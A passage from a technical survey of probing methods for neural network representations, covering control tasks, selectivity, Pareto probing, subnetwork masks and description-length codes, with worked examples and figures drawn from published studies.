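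Probe accuracies can be compared across features only if the features have similar baselines. If a feature is present in 5% of images, a probe that always predicts "absent" is 95% accurate. Using equal numbers of images with and without the feature fixes this, as does reporting the share of the feature's entropy that the probe removes. With small budgets, the result also depends on which examples are drawn, so it should be averaged over several draws.

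The inverse procedure is to fix a target accuracy and find the smallest budget that reaches it. This separates easy features better, because accuracy has a ceiling. Two features may both score 99% with 10,000 examples even though one needed only 100 to reach that score.

### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, put both procedures on one graph. The loss-data curve plots a probe's expected test loss against its number of training examples *n*:

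$$L(n) = \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 \hat p_n(Y\mid R)\big].$$

Here *R* is the representation, *Y* is the feature, and *p̂<sub>n</sub>* is the probe that the training algorithm produces from *n* random examples. The average runs over training sets as well as test inputs. Performance at a fixed number of examples is a vertical slice through this curve. A horizontal slice gives the *ε* sample complexity, the number of examples needed to bring the loss down to a chosen tolerance *ε*:

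$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{\,n : L(n)\le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The same definition works with accuracy in place of loss. Whitney and colleagues also propose surplus description length, which adds up the loss above *ε* along the curve. V-information depends only on the curve's limit as *n* grows, which is the V-entropy given the representation if training finds the best decoder in V.

To estimate *n<sub>ε</sub>*, one trains probes on data sets of several sizes and looks for the size at which the loss crosses *ε*. If the loss is still above *ε* with all the data, the size of the full data set is a lower bound on *n<sub>ε</sub>*. The search assumes that more data never makes the probe worse, which is not always true. For example, the test error of an unregularised least-squares probe typically peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of activations, so it can cross *ε* more than once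 as the data set grows.

Whitney and colleagues used this curve to choose between representations for a given task. The same curve can be used to measure feature complexity by keeping the representation fixed and varying the feature.

### A ranking that flips with the number of examples

Their main example shows why accuracy at a single dataset size can mislead. The input has *d* random bits, and the label is the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of them. One representation is the label itself, flipped with probability *α*. The other is the raw input. A probe on the noisy label can repeat it to get an accuracy of 1 − *α*, which more data cannot improve. A probe on the raw bits has to learn which bits are in the subset. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and solving these equations by Gaussian elimination finds the subset once *d* of the examples are linearly independent.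 Once the number of examples *n* exceeds *d*, the chance of having too few independent examples shrinks exponentially with *n* − *d*.

Suppose there are twenty bits and the label is flipped one time in ten. If the learner on the raw bits guesses whenever its equations don't determine the answer, the average accuracies are as follows.

| Training examples | Noisy label | Raw bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
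| 20 | 90% | 81% |
| 21 | 90% | 89% |
| 22 | 90% | 94% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% |

The noisy label looks better with up to 21 examples and worse with more. Whitney and colleagues conclude that one should fix the loss instead of the number of examples.

But the choice of *ε* can reverse the ranking too. At best, 0.47 bit of uncertainty about the noisy label remains. With a tolerance of 0.5 bit, a learner that knows the noise rate needs no examples for the noisy label, while the raw bits take 20. With a tolerance of 0.1 bit, the raw bits take 23 examples, and no number of examples is enough for the noisy label. The advantage of *ε* is that it can be chosen to suit a purpose, since an engineer may know how accurate a system has to be. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as *ε*. Someone ranking thousands of features in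 a network rarely has a required accuracy in mind, and is better off reporting *n<sub>ε</sub>* for several tolerances.

Rankings also flipped on real data. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Whitney and colleagues compared the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of an autoencoder trained on MNIST. With 60 examples, the autoencoder had the lowest loss, at 0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 examples, the photograph network was best at 0.05, and the autoencoder was worst at 0.13. (The published table mislabels these losses as validation accuracy.) For *ε* = 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 examples, the pixels needed all 31,936, and the autoencoder needed more. With only 60 examples, the method's result for every representation was "more than 60", which is less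 informative than a ranking but not misleading.

In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. With 461 examples, the losses were 0.75 for the word vectors, 0.74 for the first recurrent layer and 0.87 for the second. With 474,838 examples, they were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. Whitney and colleagues say that here too, the representation with the best validation performance depends on the dataset size, but the first recurrent layer has the lowest loss at both sizes, and only the order of the other two changes.

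### The test features under different learners

Gaussian elimination can also learn the four test features. From 50 random examples, it recovers the parity of ten bits exactly, with no information about which of the twenty bits matter. The chance that 50 examples are too few is about one in a billion.

The random table has no rule to infer, so a learner can only memorize it. If the learner is told which ten bits matter, it has seen about 5% of the 1,024 patterns after 50 examples. It gets those right and guesses the rest, so its accuracy is about 52%. To reach 95% accuracy, it must have seen 90% of the patterns. The expected share still unseen after *n* examples is (1 − 1/1024)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 10% at about 1,024 × ln 10, or 2,360 examples.

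This seems to be the large difference between parity and the random table that V-information did not show. However, the two figures come from different learning algorithms. The next table shows how many examples each algorithm needs to reach an average accuracy of 95% on each feature. The ten bits in the middle column include every bit that matters.

| Test feature | Gaussian elimination, twenty bits | Lookup table, ten known bits | Lookup table, twenty bits |
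|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 23 | about 2,360 | about 2.4 million |
| Majority of three bits | never | about 2,360 | about 2.4 million |
| Parity of ten bits | 23 | about 2,360 | about 2.4 million |
| Random table on ten bits | never | about 2,360 | about 2.4 million |

Gaussian elimination treats a single bit as the parity of a one-bit subset, which makes it exactly as hard to learn as the parity of ten bits. The majority of three bits is not a parity, and no parity agrees with it more than 75% of the time. All four features are equally hard for a lookup table. A logistic probe gives a different order again, because it can learn the single bit and the majority but not the other two.

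A budget of examples defines a measure only when combined with a specific learning algorithm. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the algorithm, including the probe's architecture and training settings, and suggest combining several algorithms in future work. Gaussian elimination would be a poor choice for real activations because it needs exact bits and a single wrong label can leave its equations without a solution. Most probes learn by gradient descent, which has great difficulty with parity.

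A budget of parameters has the same problem. One threshold unit is enough to compute the single bit or the majority, and ten hidden units can compute the parity. Networks with ten hidden threshold units can compute fewer than 2<sup>900</sup> of the 2<sup>1024</sup> possible tables on ten bits, so a random table almost certainly needs more. Limiting the number of units therefore ranks the features sensibly in principle, but the researcher measures what training finds, and a probe may fail to learn parity because of its training rather than the limit.

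### Control tasks and selectivity

High accuracy may mean that the representation makes a feature easy to read, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the feature by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate the two by training the same probe on labels with no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn this control task by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

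They tested this on ELMo's first recurrent layer, using 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are probes with hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
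| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the random one. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task, so most of the extra capacity was unnecessary. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity, although small training sets lowered accuracy on the grammatical task below. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help the MLPs.

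The second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each vocabulary word is randomly assigned one rule that it follows in every sentence: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives this probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is the result with dropout.) An MLP reached 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning that it did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. A more powerful probe may still be worth using for this task, since the bilinear probe seems to miss some of what ELMo represents about syntax.

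Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first recurrent layer and 96.6% from its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut to the part of speech.

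The random table is essentially a control task for parity. With 50 examples, Gaussian elimination gets 100% on parity but cannot learn the random table, so it is highly selective. The lookup-table learner gets about 52% on both, so its selectivity is zero. Selectivity is therefore very informative about the learner, but it doesn't by itself measure how complex parity is.

Critics dispute what the control measures. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unnatural. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model is "a pure memorizer" that guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which the control was misleading. Its probe, which prompts the frozen language model instead of adding a classifier on top, scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80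 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same study indicated that it learned the least by itself. The study questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's contribution. A representation that makes words easy to identify also helps with the control task, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

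The control also has to test for the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two language models. Selectivity here is a difference in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

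A control is itself a noisy estimate. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for signs that a language model had seen a benchmark during training, and corrected their accuracy with an estimated baseline. In four audits, the correction varied across random splits of the data 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. Accounting for this variation raised the one apparently significant *p*-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The same caution applies to selectivity, which is best estimated over several random labellings and several splits.

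Control tasks are harder to apply to image features than to word features because photographs seldom recur. A probe that has memorised a word's random tag can use it again when the word appears in the test sentences. If each image has its own random label, however, no probe can beat chance on new images, and selectivity reduces to accuracy minus a constant. The researcher must either find groups of images that can share a label or measure memorisation on the training set.

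### Plotting accuracy against probe complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that no single budget is right. With an unlimited probe, the result describes the sentence rather than the representation. With a very simple probe, the best representation for tagging parts of speech is a one-hot vector, which identifies the word with a single 1. To avoid both extremes, they train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity, which they define in four ways, including memorisation of the training set. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarises performance across all budgets.

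For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For probes with up to five hidden layers, they shuffled the labels and measured how well the probe fit the shuffled labels in the training data. For the fourth measure, they also shuffled the words. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 linear probes with a penalty on the nuclear norm, 50 with a limit on the rank, and 50 MLPs of random size.

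The choice between rank and norm was enough to change the outcome. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tagging:

| Language | BERT, norm | fastText, norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

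In Basque and Finnish, fastText is ahead of BERT when probe complexity is measured by norm, but BERT is ahead when it is measured by rank. The scale of the activations may be part of the reason. If every activation doubles, a probe can halve its weights and make the same predictions, which halves its norm but doesn't change its rank. Probe norms are therefore comparable only between representations on the same scale.

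Pimentel and colleagues write that fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can only be true of the two together, because the hypervolume of one-hot vectors alone is below BERT's in all three languages. The comparison also favours one-hot vectors because their word vectors were trained along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed, and the norm counts only the probe's matrix.

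"Pareto Probing" attributes much of the confusion to easy tasks. Looking up each word's most common tag gives 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language, which leaves little for context to add. When the task was to predict a sentence's entire grammatical tree, and complexity was measured with shuffled labels, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

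Plotting a frontier of accuracy against probe complexity shows much more than measuring accuracy at one budget, and Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve. But two of their complexity measures are of little use for ranking single features. A logistic probe for a yes-or-no feature has one row of weights, so its rank is 1 unless all the weights are zero, and its nuclear norm is just the length of the weight vector. A linear probe's frontier for the parity of ten bits is flat at 50%. The number of hidden units or the probe's ability to fit shuffled labels is a more useful horizontal axis.

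### Probing by removing weights

An added probe learns its own weights, so it may learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead look for a part of the existing network that already performs the task. They keep BERT's trained weights and learn a mask that sets some of them to zero. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so during training each entry is a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on an adjustable parameter. Gradient descent tunes these parameters to reduce the task's loss plus a penalty on the expected share of nonzero entries. A small classification head, trained at the same time, turns the output into labels. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method and rounds each entry to 0 or 1 after training.

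Cao and colleagues compared this with an MLP on three tasks. They repeated the test after resetting BERT's weights to random values, since a good probe should fail on a network that has learned nothing.

| Task | Subnetwork, trained BERT | MLP, trained BERT | Subnetwork, fully reset | MLP, fully reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 90.25 | 71.53 | 69.16 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.86 | 76.65 | 39.84 | 42.81 |
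| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.94 | 84.80 | 30.83 | 53.25 |

On the trained network, the subnetwork does better than the MLP in every comparison, but by a large margin only for names. According to the abstract, it does worse on random networks, as it should. For parts of speech, however, it does slightly better than the MLP there too.

They also varied the budget, measured as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's parameters. A mask needs one bit per entry. The coarsest mask keeps or removes each of BERT's 72 weight matrices whole, so it needs 72 bits. Even then, the mask's accuracy on parts of speech and dependencies stayed high, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. Part of this gap comes from how the bits are counted. The smallest MLP in the experiment has 1,536 weights, so it cannot get near 72 bits. The 72 bits also leave out the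 classification head, which has 768 weights for every part of speech.

Subnetwork probing removes weights, which changes the representations, so it finds features that part of the network could compute if the rest were absent. This makes it useful for studying what training has encoded in the weights, but less suited to measuring how accessible a feature is at a particular layer of the network as it normally runs.

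### How stable the rankings are

Every result depends on the probe, and a different probe can change how representations rank. Hewitt and Liang compared trained ELMo with a version whose recurrent layers were untrained. On part-of-speech tagging, the second trained layer scored higher than the untrained network with a linear probe (96.6% against 96.3%) but lower with an MLP (97.0% against 97.1%). Selectivity gave the same order with both probes on this task. On grammatical dependencies, however, selectivity was higher for the first layer with a bilinear probe and for the second with an MLP. Most of these gaps are under a percentage point, so a ranking should not rest on small differences in probe accuracy.

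In a larger comparison, *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) trained logistic probes on the frozen representations of 40 models of DNA sequences, for 100 classification tasks. It reports that the ranking of models is stable under non-linear probes, but scores depended heavily on the amount of data. The average Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.488 with all the data, 0.253 with ten examples per class and 0.106 with one. Going from all the data to ten examples per class lowered one model's score by 35% and another's by 65%, so models with similar scores can easily change places in the ranking. The loss also varied by task. With one example per class, probes lost 61.2% of their full-data score on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, and 93.5% on viral sequences.

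In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) check whether their scores depend on the choice of probe. They measure how well simple summaries of a graph, such as its density or the average of its node features, predict the graph's label. Each score is the average accuracy of two classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. They compare this score with the results of five other classifiers and flag the data sets on which the choice of classifier affects the result. They also warn that a low score may occur because the labels are noise, the classifiers failed to learn, or the label depends on a combination that the summaries leave out. To show the last case, they built artificial graphs in which neither the connections nor the node features alone predict the label, but the way the features are placed on the connections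 does. The scores on these graphs are close to chance even though the label follows a rule, much as a linear probe fails on parity.

Both checks concern whole models or data sets, and Akula and colleagues' classifiers do not take a network's activations as input. Neither check shows that a ranking of features inside one network would stay the same with a different type of probe. The test features show that it may change, so a researcher who ranks features this way should repeat the ranking with at least one other type of probe and report the rank correlation between the rankings.

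## Measuring description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a probe plus the number needed to correct its errors. A feature is complex if even the smallest possible total is large. This measure sets no limit on the probe, whereas a fixed budget sets one and ignores how much of it the probe uses. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing probe accuracy with this total in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

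Their set-up is a standard one in information theory. Alice has a list of representations *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* and a label *y<sub>i</sub>* for each. Bob has the same representations but no labels, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Suppose first that they already share a probe that gives each label a probability *p(y|x)*. To within one bit, Alice can then send all the labels with a message of length

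$$L_p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A label takes about 0.014 bits to send if the probe assigned it a probability of 99%, and 1 bit if the probe assigned it 50%. The total over all labels is the usual cross-entropy loss, so a better probe gives a shorter message. Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. On average, no code can use fewer bits per label than the conditional entropy *H(Y|X)*.

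But Bob does not have the probe that Alice trained. If sending it didn't count towards the codelength, she could train a huge probe to memorise the labels and get a codelength near zero. The codelength therefore has to include the probe, and there are several ways to do this.

### Two-part, variational and online codes

The two-part code sends the probe's weights first and the labels second. Alice and Bob agree on a prior density *α* over the *m* weights and on a precision *ε* to which Alice rounds each weight. The prior probability of a rounded set of weights *θ* is about *α(θ)ε<sup>m</sup>*, so the total is

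$$L^{\text{2-part}} = -\log_2\big(\alpha(\theta)\,\varepsilon^m\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Neural probes have too many weights for this to work well. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has about 2.07 million weights. Even at 1 bit per weight, sending them would take about 2,070 kilobits, more than twenty times the total description length with a better code.

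The variational code saves bits on weights whose exact values don't matter. Alice learns a distribution *β* over the weights instead of a single setting. She draws *θ* from *β*, sends it at a cost of −log<sub>2</sub>(*α(θ)ε<sup>m</sup>*) bits, and sends the labels as before. Bob now has all the data that Alice had, so he can run the same learning algorithm, obtain *β*, and work out the random choices that led Alice to *θ*. If Alice made those choices by reading bits from some other message, Bob has also received −log<sub>2</sub>(*β(θ)ε<sup>m</sup>*) bits of that message. Subtracting this refund removes *ε*, and averaging over *θ* gives

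$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\big],$$

where the second term is the average length of the message that carries the labels.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the labels leave the weight as uncertain as it was under the prior, describing it takes no bits. If the labels fix it near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, describing it takes 2.6 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes 5.9. Training minimises the whole expression. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours sparse probes, so training also removes unneeded neurons and shows how large a probe the feature required.

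The online code, also known as the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training algorithm and its random seed, and then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until Bob has every label.

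If the blocks end at examples *t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub> < … < *t<sub>S</sub>* = *n*, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* examples, then

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data. Each later block ended at about twice the percentage of the previous one (3.2% was followed by 6.25%), so the eleventh block completed the data set. The code therefore needs ten trained probes, and the last of them encodes half of the labels. If a probe learns from few examples, the later blocks take few bits to encode. With blocks of one label each, the expected online codelength is the area under the loss-data curve.

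Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a part for the data and a part for the model. They train one more probe on all the labels, take its loss as the data part, and attribute the rest of the codelength to the model. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, point out that the model part is only a heuristic estimate, because no procedure recovers the final probe from a message of that length.

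The online code is easier to run because it uses an ordinary probe. The variational code requires a Bayesian probe and longer training, but it shows the size of the pruned probe.

### Codelengths of the test features

The four test features have no noise, so once Bob knows the rule he needs no further bits for the labels. Suppose that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the type of rule, and that Alice only has to say which rule of that type it is. There are 20 single bits, 1,140 sets of three bits and 184,756 sets of ten bits. The costs are

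$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3,\qquad \log_2 1140 \approx 10.2,\qquad \log_2 184756 \approx 17.5,$$

and the random table costs 17.5 bits to name its ten bits plus 1,024 bits for its entries. In round numbers the features cost 4, 10, 18 and 1,042 bits. Parity and the random table, which a linear probe could barely distinguish, now differ by 1,024 bits.

These figures depend on the agreed code. If the type of rule is not known in advance and the four types are equally likely, each feature takes 2 more bits to describe and the order stays the same. Other codes have larger effects, as the table shows.

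| Test feature | Separate code for each type of rule | Code for any parity of the twenty bits | Code for any table on ten of the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 4.3 bits | 20 bits | 1,041.5 bits |
| Majority of three bits | 10.2 bits | impossible | 1,041.5 bits |
| Parity of ten bits | 17.5 bits | 20 bits | 1,041.5 bits |
| Random table on ten bits | 1,041.5 bits | impossible | 1,041.5 bits |

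In the middle column, Alice sends one bit for each input bit to say whether it belongs to the parity, so a parity of one input bit takes as many bits to describe as a parity of ten. Gaussian elimination, used as an online code, also takes 20 bits. A new example's label takes no bits if it follows from the earlier examples, and 1 bit if the example is independent of them, which can happen only 20 times.

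Codelength also depends on the representation, which makes it useful for comparing layers. The recoding described earlier replaces the tenth bit with the parity of the first ten. Parity becomes a single coordinate, so its codelength falls from 17.5 bits to 4.3. The reverse happens to the old tenth bit, which becomes a parity of ten coordinates.

The codelength from a logistic probe would not distinguish parity from the random table. The probe can do no better than chance on parity, so encoding a thousand labels takes at least about 1,000 bits, almost the same as for the random table. Description length has an advantage over V-information only if the probe can represent the rule and the training algorithm can find it.

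### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested their codes on the control task from Hewitt and Liang, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag. They used the same language model, ELMo, and the same Penn Treebank sentences, with 45 tags and 950,028 training labels. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, a setting with low selectivity. A uniform code would take about 5,200 kilobits. In the table below, layer 0 contains the word vectors that ignore context, and codelengths are in kilobits.

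| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 2, the two tasks differ by eight points in accuracy, but the random tags take six times as many bits. At layer 0, accuracy ranks them the wrong way round. A context-free vector is enough to predict a word's random tag, but not always its real one. Codelength still shows that the random tags are harder to learn, although the ratio is only about 1.7. (Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long, which is true only of the other two layers.)

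The additional bits went into encoding larger probes. Depending on the layer, variational training pruned the probes to between 33 and 75 units at the input to each of the last two weight matrices for the real tags, and to between 137 and 481 for the random tags.

Part of this result was inevitable. Random tags have no pattern across words, so with any representation the code has to convey each word's tag separately, much as it has to convey each row of the random table. The experiment shows that codelength detects the absence of a rule even when accuracy does not, which is easier than ranking two real features correctly.

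The codelength rankings were stable when Voita and Titov changed the probe. They tried one and two hidden layers, each with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. At layer 0, the random tags had longer codelengths than the real tags in all ten settings, even though their accuracy was higher in eight. For the real tags, online codelength ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits at layer 0, from 87 to 96 at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2, so the order of the layers never changed. Codelengths for the random tags varied much more, from 696 to 1,016 kilobits at layer 2, with smaller probes generally giving longer codes.

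Changing the random seed could change whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy. With one seed they scored 97.48% and 97.31%, and with another 97.38% and 97.48%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength than layer 2 with all five seeds.

Voita and Titov then compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks, ranging from parts of speech to the relation between two phrases. On parts of speech, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The random network's codelength was still much shorter than the 462 kilobits for the word vectors alone, because even random layers mix in some context.

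They report that the variational and online codes agree, which is true of large differences, but the codes sometimes conflict on smaller ones. For coreference, which asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65). The codes also disagree about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for named entities and for relations. A difference of a few percent between two codelengths is therefore weak evidence about which feature or layer is simpler.

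Codelength may not always be worth the extra work. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) defend ordinary probes for comparing a language model with pruned versions of itself. They attribute differences in score to the representations, because the representations all have the same number of dimensions and the probes all have the same capacity. They also cite an earlier study that found the same trends with ordinary probes as with codelength. Their defence is weaker when the features vary and the network stays fixed, because a probe of a given size may be larger than one feature needs and too small for another.

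Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use the online code to evaluate highlight explanations, which give each word of a prompt an importance score. The probe uses the five highest scores to predict whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They report the codelength per example alongside a normalised mutual information, which they consider prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends.

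### Codelength grows with the data

Whitney and colleagues object that codelength describes a data set of a particular size and not the feature. If *L(i)* is the expected loss after *i* examples, then

$$\mathbb E\big[L^{\text{online}}\big] = \sum_i L(i) \ \ge\ n\,H(Y\mid R).$$

If the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, the codelength grows without bound as *n* increases, even after the probe has learned everything it can. Dividing by *n* keeps the figure finite, but the average still depends on *n* because a larger *n* spreads the extra bits used during learning over more labels. In Voita and Titov's second experiment, the part-of-speech task had 2,070,382 training labels and the relation task had 6,851. Their online codelengths at layer 1 were 192 and 8.8 kilobits, or 0.09 and 1.3 bits per label. Neither comparison shows which feature is simpler, because the totals depend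 on the number of labels and the relation probe had far fewer examples to learn from.

The growth can also reverse a ranking of representations. In the earlier example, one representation is the label, flipped one time in ten, and the other is the twenty raw bits. A learner that knows the noise rate needs 0.47 bit per label with the noisy representation, while Gaussian elimination on the raw bits needs 20 bits in total. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code only up to 42 examples. The accuracy ranking reversed earlier, at 22 examples, because codelength includes the losses from the start of training.

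The ranking by codelength also changed with dataset size for real representations on Whitney and colleagues' ELMo task. With 461 examples, the codelengths were 885 nats for the word vectors, 1,009 for the first recurrent layer and 1,018 for the second (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, they were 92,403, 52,649 and 65,469, so the word vectors went from the shortest code to the longest. On the handwritten digits, the autoencoder still had a slightly shorter code than the raw pixels with 31,936 examples (4,898 nats against 5,002), although its loss was higher by then.

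Their answer is surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a tolerance *ε*:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\ L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

This is the extra description length needed to learn the labels from scratch instead of starting with a predictor whose loss is *ε*. If the loss never rises above *ε* again after reaching it, further data do not change the sum. In practice, one trains probes on data sets of increasing size, as for the online code, and computes the area under the loss curve that lies above *ε*. If the data run out before the loss reaches *ε*, the result is a lower bound, as it is for *n<sub>ε</sub>*.

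For the raw bits in the example, the surplus is about 9 bits with a tolerance of 0.5 bit and about 17 with a tolerance of 0.1. For the noisy label, it is zero with the first tolerance and infinite with the second. On the ELMo task with *ε* = 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 for the first recurrent layer, 7,070 for the second and more than 40,883 for the word vectors. The second layer's surplus was about 2.6 times the first's, while its full codelength was only about 1.2 times as long, because subtracting the tolerance removes a large amount that both layers' codelengths include.

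Whitney and colleagues also define a version with no free choice, in which *ε* is the conditional entropy of the label given the original input. This version is not bounded in general, although they describe it as bounded. If the representation has lost some of the information in the input, the loss never gets down to *ε*. Even if it has lost none, the surplus loss of a probe estimating one probability from noisy labels shrinks roughly as 1/*i*, so the sum grows by about half a bit each time the data double. For the sum to stay bounded, the tolerance *ε* has to be strictly above the lowest loss the probe can reach.

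Codelengths, like accuracies, depend on a feature's baseline. A yes-or-no feature that is present in 5% of images takes 0.29 bits per label to encode without any probe, so it can have a shorter code than a balanced feature even if the probe learns nothing about it. For a real-valued feature, such as a dictionary coefficient, the codelength depends on rounding, and each halving of the rounding step adds about 1 bit per value. Researchers can reduce both problems by using the same number of labels for every feature and reporting the reduction in codelength relative to a code that ignores the representation.

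### Bayesian evidence as a probing score

Bayesian statistics offers a related score that requires neither blocks nor a tolerance. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, treat a representation and a probe as one model and ask how probable the observed labels were under that model before it saw any of them. This probability is the model evidence. For a probe with prior *α* over its weights, it is

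$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int \alpha(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\,d\theta .$$

The evidence penalises probes that are too simple or too flexible. A probe that is too simple gives the observed labels a low probability whatever its weights. A very flexible probe can fit almost any labels, so its prior spreads probability over many possible sets of labels and leaves little for the observed set.

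Immer and colleagues mention a close connection with description length, and the chain rule of probability shows what it is:

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1},\,x_{1:i}).$$

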